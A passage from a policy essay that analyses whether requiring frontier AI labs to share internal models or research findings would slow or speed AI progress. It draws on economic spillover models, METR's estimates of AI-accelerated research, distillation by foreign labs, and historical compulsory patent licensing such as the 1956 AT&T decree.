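That is the result supporters hope for, but the example leaves out customers. Suppose the coding model would also bring in $3 billion in sales, which the labs would split if each sold one. Under the sharing rule, a lab that builds the model alone now gains $1 billion, so one of them will. The other lab does better by using the shared model, for a gain of $2 billion, than by building its own. Without the rule, both would still build. The rule therefore cuts investment in coding models from $8 billion to $4 billion, but researchers at both labs have as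 good a tool as they would without it.

The labs might also spend the savings on advantages they can keep, such as data for scientific work. That would slow the automation of AI research but could speed up progress in biology or chemistry, and total investment might not fall.

*AI 2040* applies similar reasoning to algorithms. It describes better algorithms as a lab's main protection from competitors, so publishing them all would remove the reason to race for them. The AI Futures Project treats this as a second safeguard, since its plan also has governments limit progress directly. It expects milder kinds of transparency to weaken the incentive much less.

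### Research that rivals can use

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic account of the problem. A finding may be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. Society gets the most from it if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has a financial reason to produce it. Even without a sharing rule, firms capture only part of the value, because using a finding tends to reveal it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Arrow therefore expected private firms to do too little research, especially basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research. Much of what a frontier lab learns about training fits that description, so a duty to publish could discourage this work more than product development.

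However, Arrow also saw earlier findings as the most important input to new research, apart from talent. Keeping findings secret makes research less efficient, and Arrow thought firms would do less research as a result. If labs could read each other's results, each would earn less from a discovery but would also need fewer experiments to make one.

A second argument of Arrow's is also a reason to expect more investment. A monopolist that earns 60 today and would earn 100 after an invention gains only 40 from inventing. An inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry has no old profits to lose and could gain up to 100. If sharing reduced a leading lab's profits from its current model, the lab would have less to lose by replacing it. But it would still need to earn money from the replacement, and that would depend on what it could charge for access.

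d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put numbers on the effect of sharing. In their model, two firms sell the same product. Each chooses an amount of research, x, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. The spillover, β, is the share of that benefit that also reaches the rival. If both firms do the same amount of research, each firm's unit cost falls by (1 + β)x. When each firm chooses what is best for itself, it does

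x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy the product, A is the unit cost before any research, b measures how fast the price falls as the firms produce more, and γ measures how fast research gets more expensive as one firm does more of it.

Firms invest less when they share because a firm's sales rise with twice its own cost reduction, minus its rival's. One unit of research therefore raises the firm's sales in proportion to 2 − β, where β is the fraction of the benefit that the rival gets. This factor is 2 if the rival gets none and 1 if the rival gets all of it.

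The table shows the results for a − A = 1 and bγ = 2. In the model, β is strictly between 0 and 1, so the top and bottom rows are limiting cases.

| Spillover, β | Research by each firm, x | Progress (each firm's cost reduction), (1 + β)x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

With complete sharing, each firm does half as much research as it would with no sharing, but makes just as much progress. Partial sharing produces more progress than either extreme. This pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because progress rises with (2 − β)(1 + β), where β is the degree of sharing, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The expression equals 2 at both extremes and peaks at 2.25 when β is 0.5. Extending the formula to three firms gives the same pattern.

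Research budgets would be a poor measure of progress in this model. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount done, so a firm that does half as much research spends a quarter as much. A regulator who saw budgets fall by 75% might conclude that the race had slowed, even though progress had not changed.

The effect of a sharing rule also depends on how much labs already learn from each other. They do so now through published papers, new hires and distillation, so the spillover is already above zero. If a rule raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, each firm would do about 24% less research and progress would stay the same. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 would slow progress by 14%.

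### Do two labs' discoveries add up?

The result depends on the generous assumption that the two firms' discoveries add up. In the 1988 model, each additional unit of research costs a firm more than the last. If two firms each do half of a project and share everything, together they pay half of what one firm would have paid to do it all. That could happen if the labs explored different ideas, but it is less likely if they would have run many of the same experiments.

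Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, calls the model "of questionable validity for large spillover values" for this reason. He compares it with a model by Kamien, Muller and Zang that adds together the firms' spending instead of their discoveries, so pooled research has diminishing returns, as one firm's research does. With the same numbers as before, progress in this model is 0.286 with no sharing, 0.200 with half sharing and 0.125 with complete sharing, a fall of more than half.

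AI research probably has features of both models. OpenAI had a system comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, so the two labs may have been solving many of the same problems. That favors the second model, in which sharing slows progress. But labs that could read each other's results could also divide up the remaining ideas, as in the first model.

In the 1988 model, labs would speed up if they also planned their research together. With complete sharing and a joint research budget, each firm would do 0.4 units of research instead of 0.143, and progress would rise from 0.286 to 0.8. Each firm would take the benefit to the other into account, so neither would hold back in the hope that the other would do the research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin saw this as an argument for allowing research partnerships, since the public would want more research than competing firms choose to do. Anyone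 who wants to slow AI down therefore has reason to be careful about what a sharing rule allows labs to coordinate.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that imitation discourages research. Ceccagnoli tested a model of research spending against a 1994 survey of American industrial firms. Imitation by rivals that also innovate reduced a firm's incentive to invest, but the effect was weaker where more of its rivals did not innovate. Internal model transparency would give access to rivals that innovate, so on this evidence it might discourage investment more than a release to ordinary companies would. However, the surveyed firms made very different products from those of AI labs, and no law required them to help their competitors.

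The size of the spillover would also depend on what labs had to share. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect generic research to spill over more than specific, applied development. They use a spillover of 1 only for perfect communication and full use of the results, as in a shared laboratory. Access to a finished model would fall well short of that, while total research transparency would come much closer. With access alone, a rival could have the model write code or analyze data, but it would not learn how the lab had trained the model or which attempts had failed.

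### When every finding is public at once

The effect is much larger in Gan's model of the race, in which labs share the danger of a catastrophe. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from one shared frontier. The average of their research shares, z, sets the pace, so every lab finishes on the same date, T(z), and faces the same total hazard, H(z).

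No lab can get ahead, so each of N labs has a 1/N chance of the commercial prize, Π. Each also keeps a value B if there is no catastrophe. A lab's expected payoff is

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N).

The last part no longer depends on anything the lab does. If the lab's research brings the shared finishing date forward by a month, its payoff rises by the discount rate, r, or 0.25%. It also falls by V, the hazard that a month's delay would have removed. The lab therefore wants to slow down until

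V(z) = r.

This is also the condition for the best common rule. At the racing pace, V is 8.3%, so a lab would give up 8.3% of its payoff to gain 0.25%.

Publication removes the hazard externality as well as the contest for the prize. When three labs work separately, one that finishes a month sooner gets all the benefit of that month but adds only a third of V to the industry's hazard. On a shared frontier, a lab can finish a month sooner only if all three do, which adds the whole of V. In Gan's main example, publication would lead labs to cut research from 50% of their compute to 0.06%. Ending only the contest, with each lab still on its own frontier, would lead them to cut it to 0.33%.

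Free-riding does not cause this result. All the labs have the same payoff and want the same pace, so none is hoping that another will do the research. In the model, research also costs them nothing, because the compute they take away from customers would not have earned any money. If it did, each lab would pay the full cost of its own research while everyone got the progress, and free-riding would slow the labs even further.

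The labs in Gan's model slow down only because they fear a catastrophe and expect delay to make one less likely. If they saw no danger, only the discount rate would influence them, and they would put all the compute they could into research, even with every finding public. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, publication would reduce their research share to 0.72%. Gan assumes both probabilities, but real labs would act on their own estimates, so publication would do least to slow executives who think the risk is small. The older spillover models are a better guide to how those executives would respond.

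Averaging the labs' research also means that three labs with a shared frontier progress no faster than one lab would at the same research share. This leaves out the main way sharing could speed up progress. The conclusion still holds if the labs care about the danger, because labs that got more progress from the same research would each do less of it until they returned to the pace they wanted.

The proposition applies to findings, so it has little bearing on internal model transparency. That rule would give labs equal use of any model that helps with research, but each would still train its own models with its own methods and compute. Labs would reach the next stage at different times, and a lab could still win customers by getting there first. The rule would weaken the contest without ending it, and most of the hazard externality would remain.

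Even under a full-publication rule, a lab could start a secret project, combining everything its rivals had published with its own discoveries. With all labs advancing at the same slow pace, it would be tempted to get ahead, just as it would be under a voluntary pledge, which that temptation would break. Gan presents the proposition as a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, and does not expect labs to comply without enforcement.

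### Findings that arrive late or in part

Real publication takes time, and a lab keeps its lead until its findings come out. Gan does not calculate what a delay would do, but the model's odds give a rough idea. Against two rivals that are level with each other, a lab that is m months ahead wins the prize with probability

e^(0.075m) / (e^(0.075m) + 2).

A lab's chance is one third with no lead, 38.5% with a three-month lead, and 55% with a 12-month lead. A rule that gave labs three months to publish would therefore leave a lab with about a quarter of the advantage it could get from a year of secrecy.

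This makes a rule that lets labs wait three months before publishing look fairly harmless, but such a rule would do little to weaken a race as close as the one in 2026. A follower that would have made the same discovery within three months anyway gains nothing when the leader publishes after three. The rule would stop a lab from building a very long lead, but to weaken a close race, labs would have to publish within weeks.

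Incomplete sharing could even make rivals invest more. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. A rival can infer from the warning that the lab has made progress. If evidence of danger is also a strong enough sign of a competitive threat, the rival will sometimes make its next research investment sooner, even though the warning has confirmed the danger. The most advanced labs lose the most from this response, so they withhold warnings more often. Subsidizing warnings leads to more of them, but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to invest sooner.

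Ding finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel can make this reaction much less likely. In Ding's model, the rival learns how far the lab has come but doesn't get what the lab has built, so it has to do its own research to catch up. Full access to the capability might also make the reaction less likely, because a rival that could use it right away would have less need to hurry. The worst rule for investment may be one that reveals a lab's progress but lets the lab keep the benefit.

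### What labs would still compete for

Labs would still compete for customers even if the law made research tools or findings common property. Internal model transparency would let rivals use a model in their own research, but not sell it. Anthropic's revenue comes from people who want to use its models, so it would still have most of the same reasons to improve them.

A rival with equally good technology would still find some of those customers hard to win over. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a theoretical case in which a company builds a product on one lab's model and can later switch to another's. The company gets better at adapting the first model as it uses it, so staying becomes cheaper. A lab that signs up customers early can therefore keep them after its rivals catch up, so it still benefits from being first. This advantage shrinks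 if customers can apply their experience to another lab's model.

In the same model, a mandate could reduce investment by customers instead of labs. When learning is strong, a developer may charge a low fee at first, because customers who gain experience with its model tend to stay. A rule that forces it to publish everything useful for adapting its model also makes a rival's model easier to adapt. If the developer can no longer keep its customers, it charges more while it still can. The higher fee can discourage customers from adapting the model, despite the greater openness. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so they don't test whether the developer would also cut its research.

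Compute might become more important if algorithms were public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with the compute used to train them. Greater training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was worth up to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. These figures don't fit well with the claim in *AI 2040* that algorithms are a leading lab's main protection.

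But the 80–90% mostly reflects how much more compute the best models used than smaller and older ones. It does not show what separates two labs with similar resources. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. According to the study's regression, training with that much more compute would raise a score of 50% to only about 53%. Company-specific methods explained 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models the study compared, and could easily determine which of two well-funded labs is ahead. The data also end before AI models were doing much of the labs' research.

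A rule that made algorithms public would therefore remove a real advantage, but labs would still have a strong reason to buy chips. They might buy more, because compute would be one of the few remaining ways to get ahead if every lab had the same methods. Money that now pays for secret research could go to data centers instead. Labs with more compute would also gain more from each shared finding, because they could apply it on a larger scale.

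Training data would stay private under internal model transparency, and mostly private under total research transparency, so labs could put more effort into data and less into methods they would have to share.

Know-how is also hard to share, even for a lab that wants to. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles in how much performance models from the same company got from their compute. Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes. Still, access to all of a company's methods evidently does not make its models equally efficient.

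Labs pay heavily for experienced people. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival companies, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Part of such a bonus may buy knowledge of a rival's secrets, which would be worth less if the rival had to publish them. The rest presumably buys judgment about which experiments to try and how to fix a training run that is going wrong. A rule requiring labs to share models or papers would not transfer that judgment, so labs would keep bidding for the same people.

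A rule that covered only American labs would still leave them competing with foreign ones. Gan leaves out foreign labs, but the formulas can be extended to include one. Suppose three American labs share a frontier, and an equally advanced foreign lab neither shares its findings with them nor sees theirs. The American labs would then accept a month's delay only if V were at least 1.4%, compared with 0.25% without the foreign lab and 10.6% if all four labs raced separately. By this estimate, sharing among American labs would still remove most of the pressure to race.

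That estimate depends on keeping the findings from the foreign lab, which would be nearly impossible if American labs published them. A foreign lab that read all the American research without publishing its own would always be at least level with the Americans, and could pull ahead with its own discoveries. The US government would have good reason to exempt some research from publication or to fund more of it in secret. Model access is easier to limit to certain countries, though Anthropic had no reliable way to do so in June. A rule that required sharing only among a few rival labs would involve far fewer people, and those labs already know who works for them.

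## Would sharing speed up the frontier by helping followers catch up?

A sharing rule could speed up research even if it makes labs spend less on it, because each lab that receives a better model gets more out of what it still spends. Labs already want each other's models for this reason. OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's Claude Code until Anthropic cut off their access in August 2025, shortly before GPT-5 launched. Internal model transparency would restore that access and extend it to models that Anthropic had not released.

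### Three labs and one good model

Suppose three labs each put one unit of effort a month into research. The leader's internal model triples its researchers' output, while the two followers have weaker models that raise theirs by half. The labs produce 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units of research, for a total of 6. If the followers can use the leader's model, each lab produces 3 and the total rises to 9. The total would fall back to 6 only if every lab cut its effort by a third. If they each cut it by a quarter, they would still do 12.5% more research than without sharing.

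The cut that cancels the gain is

1 − (average multiplier ÷ best multiplier),

where a lab's multiplier is the factor by which its model raises its output. Here the average is 2 and the best is 3. If the followers' own models already multiplied their output by 2.7, the average would be 2.8, and a cut of 7% would be enough. Sharing therefore adds most when the labs' tools are far apart. If every lab had an equally powerful model, sharing would add little.

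Even the leader gets better tools from sharing when the models have different strengths, as when one lab's is best at coding and another's at science. If using all three models raised every lab's multiplier to 3.3, the total would be 9.9, and the labs would have to cut their effort by 39% to cancel the gain.

### Does more research move the frontier?

These totals matter most if labs can build on each other's findings, but under internal model transparency, findings stay private. The leader produced 3 units a month before the rule and can still produce 3 after it, so the best model anywhere improves no faster unless a follower overtakes the leader or comes close enough to make the leader work harder.

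Having the same tools as the leader is not enough for a follower to catch up. Suppose the leader starts 9 units ahead, which is three months of its own work. Without sharing, its lead grows by 1.5 units a month and reaches 27 units after a year. With sharing, all three labs move at the same speed and the lead stays at 9 units. A follower can close the gap only by doing more research than the leader, using better data or copying the leader's model.

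Free-riding by the leader could slow the frontier until the followers catch up. If the leader cuts its effort by a third and the two followers don't, the leader produces 2 units a month and each follower produces 3. Total output rises from 6 units a month to 8, but the frontier moves at 2 units a month instead of 3, because the leader is still ahead. After nine months the followers draw level, and the frontier moves at 3 units a month again.

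By then the frontier is 9 units behind where it would have been without the rule. This is a delay of three months, equal to the leader's original lead. As long as one follower with the shared model keeps working at full effort, a leader that eases off cannot delay the frontier by more than that lead. With labs only a few months apart, a sharing rule can slow AI by more than a few months only if the followers ease off too.

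### Close rivals and distant ones

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains when a rival's presence makes a firm do more research. In its model, two firms improve their technology one step at a time. When the firms are level, competition lowers their profits, so each has a lot to gain by moving a step ahead. Tougher competition increases that gain, so level firms do more research. A firm that is a step behind can only draw level with its next improvement. Tougher competition makes drawing level less rewarding, so the firm does less research.

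The rate at which a firm makes its next step through research is

- √(h² + 2Δπ) − h for each of two level firms, called n₀;
- √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀ for a firm that is behind.

Here π is the leading firm's profit, and Δ is the fraction of that profit that a firm level with its rival would gain by getting ahead. Tougher competition means a higher Δ. The copying rate, h, is how quickly a follower catches up without doing any research.

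The model does not include a sharing rule, but such a rule would mainly raise h. With π = 0.5 and the toughest competition (Δ = 1), the formulas give these results:

| Copying rate, h | Research by each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Pace of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

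Easier copying makes firms do less research when they are level, as supporters of sharing hope. But it also keeps them level more of the time, and in this model the frontier moves only when firms are level. The frontier speeds up by about a third as h rises from 0 to 1, and slows down when copying is much faster. On this reasoning, a rule that helps followers catch up gradually could speed up AI, while one that gives them everything at once could slow it. Progress in D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is also fastest with partial sharing, for different reasons.

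The early speedup depends on the assumption that the leading firm does no research, because its rival would automatically copy its previous technology and stay one step behind. Real AI labs keep working when they are ahead, so helping a follower catch up would speed up the frontier less than the table suggests.

Aghion and colleagues tested the effect of competition on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They compared the firms' patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, with the profit margins in each industry. Innovation rose with competition up to roughly the level of the median industry and then fell. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms had similar productivity. The leading AI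 labs are also close in capability, so pressure from rivals probably affects them strongly. But the British data concern ordinary competition, and a rule that also gives rivals a research tool could have a different effect.

### How much do models speed up AI research?

The gap between the labs' research tools depends partly on how much the best tool helps. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, compute, staffing and AI use.

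METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a factor of 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks or because its earlier scores were too low.

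METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the rate of overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, and researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. They also use up the easy ideas sooner,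 so Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Such self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The figure of twelve is more believable because it matches Cotra's estimate, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

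The self-reports allow a rough estimate of how much a follower would gain from a better tool. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and a twelvefold gain about seven months later. If the gain triples every seven months, a lab three months behind has a gain of about 7.5-fold when the leader's is twelvefold. With equal compute, the square-root rule implies that the follower does research at 79% of the leader's speed. For a leader and two such followers, a 14% cut in effort would cancel the benefit of sharing, compared with 33% in the three-lab example. If the two followers were a year behind, they would work at 39% of the leader's speed, and the cut would need to be 41%.

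The diffusion effect is therefore probably modest among the leading American labs, and would be much larger for companies far behind them. The effect could grow if models start to improve research faster than they did this year, because a three-month gap would then mean a larger difference between the labs' tools. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D.

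### How many months separate the labs?

The top American labs are close enough that their order keeps changing. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Models with public weights are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached that score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. The lags for the earlier releases Raschka lists also range from about two to six months, with no steady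 trend. They include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Amazon has plenty of money and chips, but its model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months. Followers like Amazon could gain the most from using a leader's internal model.

A Mozilla report found a similar gap, with Chinese open models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparisons over several years are less reliable, because every benchmark suits the models of its own era. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

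In July, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted that China would have a model of Claude Fable's class before the first quarter of 2027, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By Raschka's measure, a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached that level in early November.

All these comparisons use public models. If an American lab uses a model for six weeks before releasing it, its lead over a rival's public model is six weeks longer than the comparison shows. But Chinese developers also have their models before they publish the weights, so the gap between the best internal models could be longer or shorter than the gap between public ones.

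### What has distillation contributed?

Some of this catching up comes from copying. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed large Chinese campaigns to distill their models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, testified that the American lead over foreign models was once 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped shrink it to four to six months. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3.

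None of this shows how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from Chinese labs' own research. The companies Meserole represents sell the models that others copy, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. That supports the claim that followers are catching up, but it doesn't show why.

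Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies, but distillation alone doesn't take the follower past that model. Its main effect is therefore to narrow the gap between labs. In the three-lab example, a follower that only used the leader's model stayed 9 units behind, while one that also distilled the model could close much of that gap within weeks. It would then be close enough to overtake the leader through its own research.

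A sharing rule could forbid recipients from training on a shared model's answers. Known American companies would have more to lose by breaking that condition than anonymous customers do. But the rule would also give more people access to each internal model. Just Security points out that if several American companies have comparable models, Chinese labs might need access to only one of those models to distill it. If four or five labs could use every internal model, a foreign lab would only have to get past the least careful of them.

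Labs have done little together to defend against distillation. Meserole said that, because of antitrust law, members of his forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect such cooperation, along with coordinated delays in releasing models. That protection would be more important under a sharing rule.

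### What would a US-only rule give foreign labs?

A rule that covered only American labs would give foreign labs nothing directly, but they could still benefit from what American followers did with the shared models. If Amazon used Anthropic's internal model to improve Ergo and then published Ergo's weights, Chinese labs could download the result. The rule could exclude companies that publish weights, but those companies would then stay behind.

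Foreign labs would also gain ground if American labs invested less. On the rough estimate above, a foreign lab three months behind the leader, with the same compute and no access to the shared model, does research at 79% of the leader's speed. If the American leader cut its effort by 21%, its lead would stop growing, and with a larger cut the foreign lab would catch up. Chinese labs have less compute than American ones, so the leader could cut its effort further before its lead started to shrink.

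Giving competitors access to a model probably reveals less than publishing findings does. A lab can revoke access later, which it cannot do with a finding. Anthropic seems to consider findings more sensitive, since it sells access to its public models but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

But findings can be stolen even if labs keep them private. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. If they are right, publication would help Chinese labs less than it seems, because those labs would get many of the findings anyway. It would still give them the findings sooner and more reliably, and it would help every other country as well.

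### Would China and the United States share with each other?

A Chinese lab would have good reason to want the best American internal models, as supporters of internal model transparency argue. The benefit to the United States is less clear. American labs can already download China's best open models, so they would gain access to unreleased models and a better idea of how advanced those are. Both could help the US check compliance with an agreement to slow down, but it would have to confirm that Chinese researchers were not secretly using something better, which is hard to do from outside.

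The Chinese and American governments have been moving away from sharing. In July, Axios reported that Chinese officials had met with technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. American officials were in very early talks about limiting Chinese access to American models. A source told Axios that AI was already deeply integrated into both countries' intelligence services and militaries.

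Giving the other side a model like Mythos Preview before either country had repaired its systems would hand it a weapon. Mandatory sharing between the US and China therefore looks implausible unless it is part of a much broader agreement, such as the one in *AI 2040*. An agreement to share test results but not model access would be easier to accept, but it would do nothing to equalize research tools.

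### Openness, pauses and concentrated power

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined this trade-off before labs had models that could do their research. By openness, he mostly meant releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He thought one lab becoming more open would probably speed up AI somewhat, but the effect of a general rule was ambiguous because it could also reduce investment. He also thought faster progress would leave less time for safety work. He expected extra openness to help safety work less than other AI work, because safety researchers already shared much of what they did.

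Bostrom gave more weight to how openness would affect the race. If every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ only in compute and data, and more of them would be near the front. A leader might then be unable to pause. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer that stopped to build it could lose the lead to someone less careful. In a close race, a developer would also be at a disadvantage if its safeguards made its AI slower or less capable.

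The leading labs in 2026 are already too close for a leader to pause for six months and stay ahead, though a pause of a few weeks is still possible, as Anthropic's training delay shows. With sharing, a lab that paused would lose less by stopping, because it could keep using its rivals' newest models and would restart with tools as good as theirs. But its pause would also do less to hold back the frontier, because its rivals would have the tools to continue at the leader's speed.

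Bostrom thought the main advantage of a closer race was political, because a single developer would be less likely to gain enough power to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. This concern is more immediate now that models speed up research. Without sharing, the leader in the three-lab example triples its lead in a year even though its model never improves. Cotra argues that the real acceleration could compound very quickly, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If one lab reached it with a growing lead, its rivals might never catch up.

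Internal model transparency would make this less likely, but it would spread power only among a few companies, and the public would get nothing directly. Companies with the most chips could still pull ahead, and OpenAI has almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Bostrom noted that open algorithms would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power, because compute costs money and governments can control it.

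He also described a case in which openness helps a small group take control. If enough hardware is available and one final idea is missing, a small team could use everyone's published work to find it first. This danger is greater under total research transparency than under model access, which would not give a small team the methods or chips to train its own frontier model.

### Is it easier to slow down with fewer leaders?

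Bostrom expected that more competitors would find it harder to agree on restraint, because at least one would probably be willing to continue without safeguards. The person who proposed internal model transparency concedes that a slowdown is much easier to coordinate among fewer labs, and the rule would bring lagging labs back into the race. In Gan's model, labs also race harder as their number rises.

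Each additional lab makes a voluntary pause less likely to hold. If each lab has a 90% chance of keeping its promise to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three labs and 53% with six. The success of a law binding every lab would depend less on the number of labs, though a government would still have more companies to inspect.

However, having fewer leaders does not make it easier to agree on a limit if one of them is far ahead. That lab has little reason to accept a limit that lets others catch up, and the others have little reason to accept one that preserves its lead. In the pacing agreement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm in front waits for its rival to catch up before they continue together. Sharing would narrow the gaps that make such an agreement hard to reach, but it could also increase the number of labs that have to sign.

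Lawmakers could limit sharing to the four or five labs already near the frontier. That would bring the weakest of them closer to the leader without creating new contenders. It would also exclude the companies furthest behind, where a better model would add the most to total research.

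## What happened when other industries were made to share technology?

When the US government made the telephone company AT&T share its patents in 1956, small companies gained the most, and AT&T kept expanding its research. AT&T's continued expansion is discouraging for anyone who hopes that sharing will slow AI down. But AT&T mostly had to share patents on inventions it had already made, whereas the main AI proposals would cover every future model or finding. European telephone companies faced a more similar duty because they had to keep renting their networks to rivals, and their investment seems to have suffered.

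Most of the evidence comes from patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so economists count citations to see how much other inventors use a technology. Citations measure invention, not research spending, and they don't cover whatever companies keep secret.

### What the recipients gained

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. Bell owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, and it bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and held patents in many other industries. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked and to stay out of every business except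 telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 patents held by others. Each comparison patent matched a Bell patent in year, field and number of citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. By 1955, companies could already expect free licenses, and from then until 1960 other inventors cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the decree.

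Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents to Bell in return. A small company had few patents to offer, so it may have gained more from the right to a license than from the lower price.

Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations to Bell's patents did not rise. If Bell's technology had become more useful around 1955, these companies would probably have cited it more too.

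Almost all of the increase came from outside telephone equipment, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Competitors could now use Bell's patents to make telephones, but Bell's operating companies would not connect those telephones to their network. In the version of the study published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. A company that received a frontier AI model could face a similar obstacle if it had too few chips to run the model at scale or to test ideas from it.

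The decree may also have had a broader effect. Patent applications by other companies rose by about 25% in narrow fields that contained a freed Bell patent, compared with similar fields that did not. But this rise began in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the settlement, so the decree can't explain all of it.

American chemical companies gained from a harsher form of forced sharing. During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies, which dominated synthetic chemistry. The Chemical Foundation then licensed many of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms took at least one license with about 6,900 in which they took none. In the licensed fields, American inventors obtained nearly 25% more patents a year through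 1939 than they otherwise would have. French inventors, who could not get these licenses, did not patent more in those fields.

The firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked for this by using all the confiscated patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did, and found similar effects.

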